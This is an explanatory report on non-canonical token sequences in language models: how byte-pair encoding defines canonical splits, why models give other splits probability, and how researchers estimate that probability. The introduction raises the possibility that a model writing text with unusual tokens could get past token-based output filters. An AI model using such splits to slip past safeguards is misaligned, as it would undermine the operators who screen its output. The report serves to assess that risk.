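# Non-canonical token sequences in language models: how much probability they carry and whether output filters should care

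## What is a non-canonical token sequence, and why can a model produce one?

A non-canonical token sequence spells out a text but splits it differently from how the model's tokenizer would. Tokens are the chunks of text that a large language model reads and writes, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The tokenizer converts text to tokens and back, and it always splits a given text the same way. Usually, many other splits would spell the same text. Developers mostly train language models only on the tokenizer's splits, but the models can produce the others too. After the tokenizer converts the tokens back to text, a reader cannot tell which split the model used.

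Non-canonical token sequences are relevant to AI safety because many services screen a model's output before a user sees it. Some of these safeguards check the text, while others depend on the tokens. A model that can write the same words with unfamiliar tokens might, in principle, get past a safeguard that depends on tokens. The seriousness of this risk depends on how such sequences arise and how much probability models give them.

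### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

A tokenizer has a vocabulary, which is a finite list of tokens, each with its own string and number. In OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, "the" is token 1169. Encoding turns text into tokens by fixed rules. Decoding turns tokens back into text by looking up each token's string and joining the strings in order.

The model handles only tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. This repeats until the model emits a special end token. Decoding then turns the tokens into the text the user sees. The encoder converts the training data and the prompt into tokens, but it isn't used to generate the output.

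Nearly all current models encode text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method and Sennrich and colleagues adapted to language in 2016. Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, name GPT-5 and Qwen-3 among the models that use it. To build a BPE tokenizer, a developer starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. The developer records the merge as a rule, replaces the pair throughout the sample, and counts again. Many thousands of rounds produce a vocabulary and an ordered list of merge rules. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters or bytes and applies the rules in that order.

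*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses the toy vocabulary {a, ab, b, c, ca, cab}, which is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its merge rules are as follows:

1. c + a → ca
2. a + b → ab
3. ca + b → cab

The word "cab" starts out as [c, a, b]. Rule 1 joins the first two letters, leaving [ca, b]. Rule 2 joins an a to a b that follows it, but it doesn't apply here because the a is now part of ca. Rule 3 joins the remaining two tokens into [cab]. If the list had ended after rule 2, the encoding would have been [ca, b]. It still couldn't have been [c, ab], because rule 1 joins the a to the c before rule 2 is applied. BPE never undoes a merge, so early merges limit which later rules can apply.

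### One text, many sequences

Encoding yields one sequence for "cab", but four sequences decode to it: [cab], [ca, b], [c, ab] and [c, a, b]. The same happens with real vocabularies. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Meta's Llama 2, whose tokenizer encodes "Tokens" as [Tok, ens]. The vocabulary also contains en and s, so [Tok, en, s] decodes to the same word.

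The canonical token sequence for a text is the one the tokenizer produces. Any other sequence that decodes to that text is non-canonical. Chirkova and colleagues call the canonical sequence the "default" tokenization, and others call it "valid".

A token sequence s is canonical if and only if decoding it and then encoding the resulting text gives back the same sequence, or enc(dec(s)) = s. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the round-trip test in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. Encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the original text, so doing the steps in that order can't distinguish canonical sequences from non-canonical ones.

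The round-trip test can go wrong when a model's output contains an incomplete character. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and a single emoji can take four of them. A model may stop after three, leaving bytes that correspond to no character. Common software libraries silently drop or replace these bytes, so the test no longer checks what the model wrote. Vieira and colleagues wrote their own implementation of BPE to avoid this.

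The canonical sequence often has the fewest tokens or the longest ones, but BPE guarantees neither. Vieira and colleagues give short examples of exceptions from GPT-2.

| Token sequence | Canonical sequence for the same text |
|---|---|
| [th, e] | [the] |
| [tha, n, ks] | [thanks] |
| [th, x] | [th, x] |
| [Th, ing] | [T, hing] |
| [Th, inging] | [T, hing, ing] |

A tokenizer that always took the longest matching token would begin "Thing" with Th, but GPT-2's begins with T because of the order in which it applies its rules. GPT-2's token numbers follow that order: ing is 278, hing is 722 and Th is 817. By the time the tokenizer reaches the rule for Th, the h is already part of hing. In the last row, the canonical sequence is also the longer one, with three tokens rather than two.

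Which token sequence is canonical also depends on the program that applies the merges, not only on the list of merges. The procedure described above goes through the rules once, from first to last. Another common implementation, in the SentencePiece library, applies the highest-ranking merge available anywhere in the text at each step, even if it ranks above a merge already applied. The two procedures agree on an ordinary list of rules, but Jiang and Gong construct a list on which they differ. Its first rule joins aa with a and its second joins a with a, so the text "aaaa" becomes [aa, aa] under the single pass and [aaa, a] under SentencePiece. They could usually reorder a real tokenizer's rules so that both procedures gave the same result, but they found that no reordering could work for one tokenizer, Google's Gemma 3, because of its merges for runs of newlines.

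### How many there are

"Cab" has two gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left alone. This vocabulary contains every piece that could result, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible sequences. Each further character adds a gap, so the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. Real vocabularies lack many of the possible pieces, so the growth is slower but still exponential. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of encodings for "Hello, world". Geh and colleagues counted the ways to tokenize the abstract of their own paper with Llama 2's vocabulary and got more than 10^267.

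There are too many sequences to list, but they are easy to count. Geh and colleagues draw a diagram with a node for each position in the text and an arrow for each token that fits between two positions, so that every path from start to finish is one tokenization. For "cab", there is one way to reach the point after "c" and two ways to reach the point after "ca", either by adding "a" to "c" or by taking "ca" in one step. You can reach the end by adding "b" to either of those two, adding "ab" to "c", or taking "cab" in one step, so there are 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 tokenizations. The work of counting grows with the number of arrows rather than the number of paths.

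Experimenters also use the diagram to sample splits at random. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares a text's canonical sequence with randomly sampled non-canonical ones and with the extreme case, in which every character is its own token.

The number of possible token sequences doesn't determine how much probability a model gives to the non-canonical ones. Most of those 10^267 sequences could have probabilities so small that even their sum is negligible.

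### Why a model gives them any probability

If the training data hold only canonical sequences, one might expect a model to write nothing else. The first obstacle is the formula at the end of the model's computation. The model gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token t with score z_t,

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

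where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token gets some probability at every step. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps, and a product of positive numbers is positive. As Vieira and colleagues point out, a model of this design must therefore give a nonzero probability to every token sequence there is, canonical or not.

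The softmax does not determine how large that probability is. Training pushes down the scores of tokens that do not come next in the data, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the probability of non-canonical sequences could shrink towards zero. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) attribute the remaining probability to the finite size of real training data. The model does not contain the merge rules and has to learn their effects from examples, which are plentiful for common English words and scarce for rare names or small languages. The probability tends to be larger where examples are scarce. Vieira and colleagues also note that the canonical share of all token sequences falls exponentially with length, so small errors can spread over a very large number of non-canonical sequences.

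*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Given the prompt "Hello wor", a person would continue with "ld". But in this tokenizer, "world" with the space before it is a single token, and the encoder never places the token "ld" after the token " wor". The model gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gave the single token " world" a probability of 0.03, sixty times as much, although the prompt contained less of the word. Training had in effect taught the model not to finish the word with "ld", but had not brought the probability to zero.

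The example also shows how a prompt can lead to a non-canonical sequence. The tokens for "Hello wor" are canonical, and so is "ld" by itself, but the combined sequence is not. Such an output therefore counts as non-canonical only if one tests it together with the prompt.

Models also write non-canonical sequences without an awkward prompt. Chatzi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German. They obtained two identical translations, one with 26 tokens and one with 28, because the model had split the words "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. Since a text has only one canonical sequence, at least one of them was non-canonical.

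Some developers have deliberately trained models on several splits of the same word. BPE dropout, a training method from 2020, does this by skipping merge rules at random during encoding, so that the model handles noisy input better. Geh and colleagues expect such a model to put more probability on non-canonical sequences, because its training data included them.

### Once non-canonical, always non-canonical

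With plain BPE, once a model writes a token that makes its sequence non-canonical, no later tokens can make the sequence canonical again. In the toy vocabulary, [c, ab] is non-canonical because "cab" encodes as [cab]. If the model adds another c, the text becomes "cabc", which encodes as [cab, c], so [c, ab, c] is also non-canonical. Equivalently, every prefix of a canonical sequence is canonical, which this report calls the prefix property.

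Chatzi and colleagues, who call such tokenizers "non-recovering", prove this by contradiction. Let s be a non-canonical sequence and t one further token, and assume that s followed by t is canonical. Then encoding the joined text must produce exactly s followed by t. No merge can have crossed the boundary between them, because that would have left a token permanently spanning it. So the merges that built s used only the text of s.

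Because s is non-canonical, running the encoder on its text alone produces a different sequence, so the list of merges in this separate run must differ from the list that built s. At the first difference, the separate run applies a higher-ranking merge than the joined run does. But both runs had treated this stretch of text identically up to that point, so the same merge was available in the joined run, and BPE would have had to apply it. If instead the lists match until one ends, the run with the shorter list stopped while a merge was still possible, which BPE does not do. Both cases are impossible, so the assumption is false.

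Jiang and Gong reach the same result with a shorter argument and credit the underlying observation to Berglund and van der Merwe (2023). A merge can erase a boundary between tokens but cannot create or move one. Any boundary in the finished encoding was therefore there from the start, and the text to its left went through the same merges as it would have with nothing to its right.

Because of the prefix property, a single departure from the canonical tokenization makes the whole output non-canonical, even if the model tokenizes all the other words canonically. Longer outputs have more places where this can happen, which is how Chatzi and colleagues explain why they fail the round-trip test more often. The property also lets software detect the failure at the token where it happens, and methods that mask such tokens during generation rely on this.

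For BPE, the check at each step takes little computation. Vieira and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues both prove that a sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so each step only needs to check the new token with the one before it. Both proofs assume that every token in the vocabulary encodes to itself. Real vocabularies contain some tokens that do not, but the encoder can never produce them, and removing them changes no encoding.

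Other types of tokenizer need separate treatment, and published claims about them conflict. The pair test fails for WordPiece, which is used in Google's older model BERT and takes the longest matching token at each point. With the vocabulary {a, b, c, abc}, the pairs [a, b] and [b, c] are both canonical, but [a, b, c] is not, because the encoder would choose abc. Vieira and colleagues write that the prefix property also fails for longest-match tokenizers, but Chatzi and colleagues prove that it holds. Their argument is convincing: if the encoder would have chosen a longer token somewhere in s, that token still fits when more text follows. They also prove the property for Unigram, which picks the split with the highest score.

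### The newline exception

In real tokenizers, a pre-tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, mostly at spaces and punctuation. BPE then works inside each piece, so no token can cross a cut. The prefix property still holds as long as adding more text doesn't change the earlier cuts. Chatzi and colleagues show that this requires exactly that whenever the pre-tokenizer leaves a string whole, it also leaves every prefix of that string whole. They add that the pre-tokenizers in use mostly satisfy this condition, with exceptions for whitespace and common English contractions.

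Vieira and colleagues describe the clearest exception, which occurs in GPT-2. When a text ends with "Hi," followed by two newlines, the pre-tokenizer keeps the newlines in one piece, BPE merges them, and the canonical sequence ends in a single double-newline token, number 628. If the letter "I" is then added, the pre-tokenizer separates the two newlines, because it splits off the last whitespace character of a run when text follows. This rule suits spaces, since GPT-2 attaches a space to the word after it, but a newline does not attach to a word, so each newline becomes its own piece. BPE can no longer merge them, and the canonical sequence now contains two single-newline tokens, both number 198, and then the "I".

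If a model writes this text one token at a time and produces two single newlines, its output at that point fails the round-trip test, because the tokenizer would have used token 628. When the model adds the I, the whole sequence passes. The output has become canonical again, which cannot happen with plain BPE.

Vieira and colleagues ran into this in their experiments. Their fast pair test ignores the pre-tokenizer, so it rejected some pairs that do occur in canonical text. They ran the test on a body of canonical text, collected the pairs it wrongly rejected, and exempted them, which occasionally lets a non-canonical pair through. Measuring how often models write non-canonical sequences raises a similar problem. If a length limit cuts off a GPT-2 output just after two single-newline tokens, the round-trip test counts that output as non-canonical, although one more letter would have made it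 canonical.

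## What does "probability mass" mean here, and how is it estimated?

Probability mass is an amount of probability. Researchers measure how much of it lies on non-canonical sequences in two ways. Some take an existing text and work out how a model divides that text's probability among the sequences that decode to it. Others have the model generate text and count the outputs that fail the round-trip test. The same model can look almost perfectly canonical on one measure and mostly non-canonical on the other, so a published percentage means little unless the reader knows which quantity it describes.

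### Three quantities

For a given text x, the marginal probability is the sum over every token sequence s that decodes to it:

p(x) = Σ p(s), over all s with dec(s) = x.

The canonical share is the fraction of this sum that comes from the canonical sequence:

canonical share of x = p(enc(x)) / p(x).

For example, the word "cab" has four token sequences. Suppose the model's first token is "cab" with probability 0.08, "c" with probability 0.05 and "ca" with probability 0.02. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.

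| Token sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] (canonical) | 0.08 | 0.080 |
| [c, ab] | 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.010 |
| [ca, b] | 0.02 × 0.25 | 0.005 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.005 |

The marginal probability of "cab" is 0.10. The canonical sequence holds 0.08 of that, so the canonical share is 80%.

The canonicality rate, Z, concerns everything the model might write rather than one text. Vieira and colleagues define it as the probability that a sequence sampled from the model is canonical, which is the sum of p(s) over all canonical sequences. Each text has exactly one canonical sequence, so the same sum can run over texts:

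Z = Σ p(x) × (canonical share of x), over all texts x.

Z is therefore the average canonical share across texts, weighted by how often the model would write each one. Measurements on news articles or tweets average over texts that people wrote, which may contain quite different words from the model's own outputs, so the two kinds of study could disagree even if neither contained errors.

Studies of given texts usually report a relative gap in log-likelihood instead of a share. The probability of a long text is too small to print, so researchers use its negative logarithm, −log2 p(x), measured in bits. A less probable text has more bits. For "cab", the canonical sequence alone gives 3.64 bits and the marginal gives 3.32, so the gap is 0.32 bits. Dividing by the three characters gives 1.21 and 1.11 bits per character, with a gap of 0.107. The relative gap is the gap divided by the canonical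 figure, which is 8.8% here, while 20% of the probability is non-canonical for the same word and model.

### Converting between them

To turn a gap back into a share, multiply the gap g in bits per character by the number of characters n:

canonical share = 2^(−g × n).

For a fixed gap per character, the canonical share shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. Chirkova and colleagues measured a gap of 0.005 bits per character for GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, a relative gap of 0.45%. At that gap, the canonical share is 71% for a 100-character sentence, 3% for 1,000 characters, and 0.003% for 3,000 characters, which is roughly the length of the 800-token sequences they scored. So even a small gap can mean that nearly all of a long text's probability lies on non-canonical sequences.

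This happens because the canonical shares of individual words multiply. If each of 100 words has a 99% canonical share, independently of the others, the whole text has a share of 0.99^100, or 37%. The other 63% is spread over many non-canonical sequences. The canonical sequence is still by far the most probable single sequence, since changing the split of any one word makes the sequence at most 1/99 as probable.

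Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) reports how far it fell when the probabilities of many tokenizations were added together. The largest improvement was 1.9%, on English abstracts from a preprint server, where perplexity fell from 179.20 to 175.87. In bits per word, that is a fall from 7.49 to 7.46, or only 0.36%. Percentages from the two papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

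For sampled outputs, the useful approximation starts from a leak e, the probability at each step that the model picks a token that makes the sequence non-canonical. With plain byte-pair encoding, one such token spoils the whole output, so an output of n tokens is canonical only if the model avoids the leak n times:

Z ≈ (1 − e)^n.

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being non-canonical, the probability that the whole output is canonical (Z) is about 90% for 100 tokens and 37% for 1,000 tokens. Most outputs of 1,000 tokens would therefore contain at least one non-canonical token.

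Real leaks vary. They are larger for rare names and small languages, and using the average leak in the formula underestimates Z. Suppose half of a model's outputs have no leak and the other half have a leak of 0.2%. The average is again one in a thousand. But at 1,000 tokens, all of the first half and 13.5% of the second half are canonical, so Z is 57% rather than the 37% calculated from the average.

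### Why the sum is hard to compute

Adding up the probabilities of four token sequences for "cab" is easy. For longer texts, the multi-valued decision diagram that Geh and colleagues use to count tokenizations looks promising for adding up their probabilities too. A short recursive program builds the diagram from the front of the text, storing each finished part and reusing it when another path leads there.

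For "cab", the diagram has four nodes and six arrows, one for each token in the toy vocabulary. If no token is longer than 20 characters, a text of 1,000 characters needs at most 20,000 arrows, however many paths run through them.

If every token had a fixed probability, the program could also use the diagram to compute the marginal. It would keep a running total of probability at each node instead of a count. For each arrow into a node, it would multiply the total at the arrow's start by the token's probability, then add up these products.

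This method doesn't work for a language model because the model's probabilities depend on the path. In the example, the last token b has probability 0.25 after [ca] and 0.5 after [c, a]. Both paths pass through the same node, so the arrow leaving it can't have a single probability. If only the previous token mattered, giving each node a separate copy for each token that can lead to it would fix the diagram. But a language model's probabilities depend on all earlier tokens, and a diagram with a separate node for every possible history would be no smaller than the full list of tokenizations.

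A cleverer diagram is unlikely to help. Geh and colleagues prove in their first theorem that deciding whether a text has any tokenization with a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

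The proof turns 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about tokens. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition specifies values for up to three variables and is met if at least one of those variables has its specified value.

Geh and colleagues write one "abc" per variable, then one "d" per condition, and use the vocabulary {a, bc, ab, c, d}. Each "abc" can split only as [a, bc], which stands for true, or [ab, c], which stands for false. With two variables and the single condition "the first is true or the second is false", the text is "abcabcd". It has four tokenizations, one for each choice of values, and only [ab, c, a, bc, d] breaks the condition.

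The proof then defines a model that gives all these tokenizations the same probability up to the first "d". After that, the model gives each "d" a probability of 0.9 if the earlier splits meet the matching condition, and a much lower probability if they do not. With a suitable threshold, a tokenization can pass only if every "d" gets 0.9, which means its splits solve the 3-SAT problem. Checking a proposed tokenization is quick, because the model only has to score it once.

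The second theorem is that computing the marginal probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a problem. The proof uses the same text but gives each "d" a probability very close to 1 if its condition holds and very close to 0 if it fails. Every solution then adds nearly the same amount to the marginal, and everything else adds almost nothing. Dividing the marginal by that amount and rounding gives the number of solutions, which would be three in the two-variable example.

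The same construction also limits sampling. The marginal is far smaller when no solution exists than when at least one does, so even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would solve 3-SAT. No fast method can guarantee that accuracy for every model unless NP-complete problems are much easier than most computer scientists believe.

Both theorems are about the worst case. They assume that some language model can produce any chosen next-token probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including probabilities that depend on whether a logical condition holds. There is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to behave like this, and its marginal may be easy to approximate because a few sequences carry most of the probability.

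Geh and colleagues searched the diagram for the most likely tokenization using branch and bound. The search starts with the canonical sequence as the best so far and abandons any partial path whose probability falls below that of the best sequence so far, since further tokens can only lower the probability. They lengthened a test sentence word by word and limited each search to an hour. The search never found a more likely tokenization than the canonical one for this sentence, but its running time grew exponentially with length.

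### Importance sampling

Since nobody can add up all the terms for a long text, researchers estimate the sum from a sample. Letting the model write freely and counting how often it produces the text would be hopeless. Even the invented "cab" would turn up only once in ten attempts, and a given paragraph would practically never appear. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing only sequences that decode to the right text. It needs a proposal, q, which is a probability distribution over those sequences that is easy to sample from. The procedure has four steps:

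1. Draw a token sequence s from the proposal and note its probability q(s).
2. Score s with the language model to get p(s).
3. Divide p(s) by q(s) to get the weight of the draw.
4. Repeat, and average the weights.

The division corrects for the proposal's preferences. If the proposal draws some sequence twice as often as it should, each of those draws counts half as much. In symbols,

p(x) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)],

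which is the average weight under q. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every sequence to which the model gives some probability.

The error of a single estimate depends on the proposal. The ideal proposal would draw each sequence in proportion to its true share of the text's probability. For "cab", it would draw [cab] 80% of the time and [c, ab] 10% of the time. Every weight would then equal the marginal, 0.10, so one draw would be enough, as Chirkova and colleagues point out. But calculating the shares requires the marginal, which is the quantity being estimated, so practical proposals try to approximate the ideal without it.

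### Three proposals

Cao and Rimell used the unigram tokenizer they had trained their language models with as the proposal. It gives each token a fixed score and multiplies the scores of the tokens in a split. Because a token's score doesn't depend on the rest of the split, the running-total method works, and a program can draw splits from the tokenizer with exactly known probabilities. BPE tokenizers have merge rules instead of scores, so this approach doesn't work for GPT-2 and most later models.

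The tokenizer's scores also ignore context, so the splits it scores highest may not be the most probable under the language model. For example, the tokenizer may split a name differently in two paragraphs, while a language model gives much higher probability to repeating the first split. Cao and Rimell therefore also tried drawing one split for each distinct word and using it throughout the document. Even so, only about 5 of 128 tokenizations contributed much to the estimate on their English abstracts.

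Chirkova and colleagues build the proposal distribution from the language model's own scores, so their method works with any tokenizer. They cut the text into blocks, mostly at spaces, so a block is usually a word. For the first block, they list the possible splits into tokens, score each one with the model, rescale the scores to add up to 1, and draw one split with those probabilities. They repeat this for each later block, scoring its splits given the ones already drawn.

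This proposal would be ideal if the whole text were a single block. With several blocks it is an approximation, because each word's split is drawn without accounting for its effect on the probability of later words.

This estimate takes a lot of computing. Chirkova and colleagues scored up to 128 splits per block, preferring those with the fewest tokens, and drew 30 tokenizations of each text. Evaluating GPT-2, at 126 million parameters, took 24 to 48 hours on one GPU for each dataset. The limit of 128 seems harmless, since the first ten splits accounted for 99.95% of the draws in their test. They also listed every tokenization of seven short phrases to compute the exact marginals. For the misspelt "Did organgatuangs fly", scoring only the canonical tokenization gave a figure about 0.024 bits per character too high, while their estimate was off by less than 0.001.

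Geh and colleagues sample one token at a time, using a method they call one-step look-ahead and credit to Chirkova and colleagues. At each step, they use the diagram to find which tokens fit the remaining text, set the probability of all others to zero, rescale the remaining probabilities, and draw a token. The model runs once per token, and the method doesn't require listing the ways to split a word. However, the method is greedy, so it may pick a token that fits now but leads to an improbable continuation.

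In the invented example, the tokens that can start "cab" are cab, c and ca, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, which rescale to 53%, 33% and 13%. The proposal picks c a third of the time because the rescaling doesn't yet account for the next step, where the model gives ab and a only 0.2 each after c.

| Token sequence | True share | Look-ahead draws it | Weight of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
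| [cab] | 80% | 53.3% | 0.150 |
| [c, ab] | 10% | 16.7% | 0.060 |
| [ca, b] | 5% | 13.3% | 0.0375 |
| [c, a, b] | 5% | 16.7% | 0.030 |

Averaging the weights by how often each occurs gives 0.10, the correct marginal. But no single draw gives 0.10, and nearly half give 0.06 or less. The block method would treat "cab" as one block and return 0.10 every time.

### When the estimate misses the heavy sequences

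With two look-ahead draws for "cab", there is a 22% chance that neither is the canonical sequence. The estimate is then at most 0.06, which must be too low because the canonical sequence alone contributes 0.08 to the true marginal. The risk of missing the canonical sequence grows with length, because the proposal has to make the canonical choice at every step to draw it.

On German web text, Cao and Rimell measured a perplexity of 194.02 using the canonical sequences. The true marginal perplexity can only be lower, but their basic sampling estimate was 219.63. Forbidding repeated draws, so that the sample covers more sequences, only reduced the estimate to 219.19. Scoring the tokenizer's preferred sequence exactly and sampling only the rest brought it down to 193.68, and using the same split for every occurrence of a word lowered it further to 192.84.

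They also tried skipping the sampling and adding up the probabilities of the 128 sequences that the tokenizer rated highest. This sum is always too small because it leaves out positive terms, but it gave 192.21, the best figure for this dataset.

Chirkova and colleagues found a similar problem with the cap their program places on block length. If the cap is too low, it can cut a canonical token in two, and the canonical sequence can then never be drawn. They tested this on Urdu text with BLOOM, an open multilingual model. With a cap of 19 characters, the program cut a canonical token in only 0.3% of blocks, and the estimated gap was 0.0019 bits per character. With a cap of 21, it cut none, and the estimated gap was 0.0087, more than four times as large. They recommend setting the cap to the length of the longest canonical token in the data.

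Missing a high-probability non-canonical sequence is harder to notice than missing the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that whenever an estimate differed greatly from the canonical probability, the sample had contained no canonical sequence. They take this as further evidence that most of the probability is canonical. It does show that the canonical sequence outweighs the others they drew. But if they never drew a high-probability non-canonical sequence, the estimate would settle near the canonical probability and look reliable. Confidence intervals don't solve this. Chirkova and colleagues, for example, compute theirs by resampling the draws they already have, which can't reveal a sequence they never drew.

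### The bias from taking logarithms

Importance sampling gives the right marginal on average, but the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm falls more steeply below any point than it rises above it. For example, an estimate of half the true value lowers the logarithm by one bit, while an estimate of 1.5 times the true value raises it by only 0.58 bits.

With a single look-ahead draw for "cab", the logarithm of the weight averages −3.61 over many repetitions, while the logarithm of the true marginal is −3.32. The canonical sequence alone has a log probability of −3.64. The measured gap between the marginal and the canonical sequence would therefore average 0.03 bits instead of the true 0.32, missing nine tenths of the effect of non-canonical sequences.

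Cao and Rimell recommend reducing this bias by averaging many weights before taking the logarithm. The bias shrinks with more draws and with a proposal closer to the ideal, but its direction stays the same. Because of this bias and the missed sequences, published gaps are more likely to be too small than too large, and canonical shares calculated from them are more likely to be too high.

### Estimating the canonicality rate

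Z is easier to estimate in principle, because it doesn't require summing over the tokenizations of any particular text. The direct method is to sample outputs from the model, apply the round-trip test to each, and report the fraction that pass. If 1,800 of 2,000 outputs pass, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If all 2,000 pass, the rate of non-canonical outputs is probably below 0.15%, but we cannot tell from this sample how far below.

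The estimate depends on the experimental settings. Prompts determine which languages and topics the model writes about, and a length limit determines how many chances it has to produce a non-canonical sequence. Vieira and colleagues cut GPT-2's outputs off at 1,024 tokens because the model tends to ramble, and they warn that its real canonicality rate is probably much lower than their estimate. The sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, also changes Z. Chatzi and colleagues set it to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many services also exclude the least probable tokens at each step, which would usually raise Z because most non-canonical continuations are improbable.

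Vieira and colleagues estimate Z with a different method, which can detect much smaller amounts of non-canonical probability. They sample from a masked version of the model, in which every token that would make the output non-canonical has probability zero. At each step, they record the total probability that the original model gave to the permitted tokens. They multiply these totals to get the output's weight, then average the weights of many outputs to estimate Z. For example, if the totals for a three-step output were 0.999, 0.98 and 1, its weight would be 0.979.

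This is importance sampling again, with the masked model as the proposal. Rescaling the permitted tokens makes each canonical output more probable than under the original model, and the weight exactly undoes this increase. The weighted average therefore equals Z, the total probability that the original model gives to canonical outputs.

The weight is also a more exact version of (1 − e)^n, using the actual leak at each step instead of a constant. Each output contributes a number between 0 and 1 rather than a pass or a fail, so even a leak of one in a million affects the estimate. Vieira and colleagues used 2,000 samples for each model. The method requires the model's full probabilities at every step, which most commercial services don't provide.

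### Errors in the canonicality test

Both ways of estimating Z rely on a program that decides whether a sequence is canonical. For the mask, Vieira and colleagues use their fast pair test, which ignores the pre-tokenizer. When the test wrongly rejects a canonical token, such as the second of two single newlines in GPT-2, the method counts that token's probability as leaked, and the estimate of Z is too low. Wrongly accepted tokens make the estimate too high unless the finished output also has to pass an exact round-trip test.

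Rewriting a pre-tokenizer from a description of its intended behavior is risky, because real ones have quirks. GPT-2's is meant to keep a possessive 's as one piece, and it does so in "OpenAI's system". But Vieira and colleagues found that in "OpenAI Inc.'s system" it groups the full stop with the apostrophe and leaves the s by itself. A rewrite without this quirk would give a different canonical sequence, so the safest round-trip test uses the tokenizer that prepared the model's training data.

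Incomplete characters usually lower the estimate of Z because common libraries silently drop or replace them. If a length limit cuts off an output in the middle of an emoji, the output fails the round-trip test even if the model split every byte canonically. This is most likely to affect experiments with short length limits and many emoji or non-Latin characters.

### Counting tokens in closed models

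Companies that sell access to a model often return only the text, so outsiders cannot run the round-trip test. But most of them charge by the token and therefore report how many tokens each output used. Chatzi and colleagues instead compare this count with the number of tokens in the canonical sequence for the same text. If the two differ, the output must have been non-canonical.

An output can have as many tokens as its canonical encoding and still be non-canonical. For example, GPT-2's canonical [T, hing] and the non-canonical [Th, ing] both have two tokens. The counts also match if one word uses an extra token and another uses one fewer. The token-count test therefore gives a lower bound on the rate of non-canonical outputs.

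Even the lower bound requires counting only the tokens in the visible output. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the provider bills for those tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Chatzi and colleagues chose the lowest reasoning setting and subtracted any remaining reasoning tokens. The count would also have to exclude any other tokens that a provider bills for but does not show, or canonical outputs would look non-canonical.

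A second test doesn't require knowing the tokenizer. Chatzi and colleagues sent each prompt to a model 100 times and looked for pairs of outputs with identical text but different token counts. At least one output in such a pair must be non-canonical. To get enough identical texts, they chose tasks that leave little room for variation, such as translating a short passage or correcting its spelling.

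This test misses more than the comparison with canonical counts does, because a model that always split a word in the same non-canonical way would never produce a mismatched pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced no mismatched pairs in the German tasks, although the comparison with canonical counts had shown that a few of its outputs (under 1%) were non-canonical.

The share of mismatched pairs also differs from the share of non-canonical outputs. If 5% of the outputs with a given text have one extra token and the rest are canonical, then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the pairs have different lengths, which is nearly double the share of non-canonical outputs.

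## How much of a given text's probability lies outside its canonical encoding?

A short text in ordinary English usually has about 99% or more of its probability on its canonical token sequence, but a passage of several hundred words can have nearly all of it on non-canonical sequences. Most of the measurements come from three studies published between 2021 and 2024, on models that are small and old by today's standards. Their main figures are compatible with a tiny canonical share for long texts, even though they look negligible.

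### Small average gaps

Cao and Rimell trained English and German models on news articles, then scored up to 500 documents from each of several sources. The table compares the perplexity of the canonical sequences with the lowest estimate of the marginal perplexity.

| Text | Canonical | Marginal | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news, not in the training data | 22.62 | 22.56 | 0.3% |
| A different English news collection | 37.09 | 36.88 | 0.6% |
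| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | 0.8% |
| English preprint abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | 1.9% |
| German news, not in the training data | 37.16 | 37.08 | 0.2% |
| German Wikipedia | 66.08 | 65.63 | 0.7% |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 | 0.9% |

Adding the non-canonical sequences made almost no difference on news text similar to the training data, but the improvement grew as the text became less similar.

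To find a predictor of large gaps, they also measured how evenly their tokenizer spread its own probability over each document's possible splits. Documents with a more even spread tended to have larger gaps, with rank correlations of 0.57 in English and 0.49 in German. But some documents had large gaps even though the tokenizer strongly favored one split.

Chirkova and colleagues tested two models, the smallest GPT-2 and a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored up to 100 passages from each source, each 800 tokens long and absent from the models' training data. They describe the relative gap in log-likelihood as usually below 0.5%, but this holds for only about half of the sixteen combinations of model and text. On tweets, the gap was 1.56% for GPT-2 and 1.32% for BLOOM. It was 1.31% on Basque, 1.00% on Urdu and 0.98% on C++ code.

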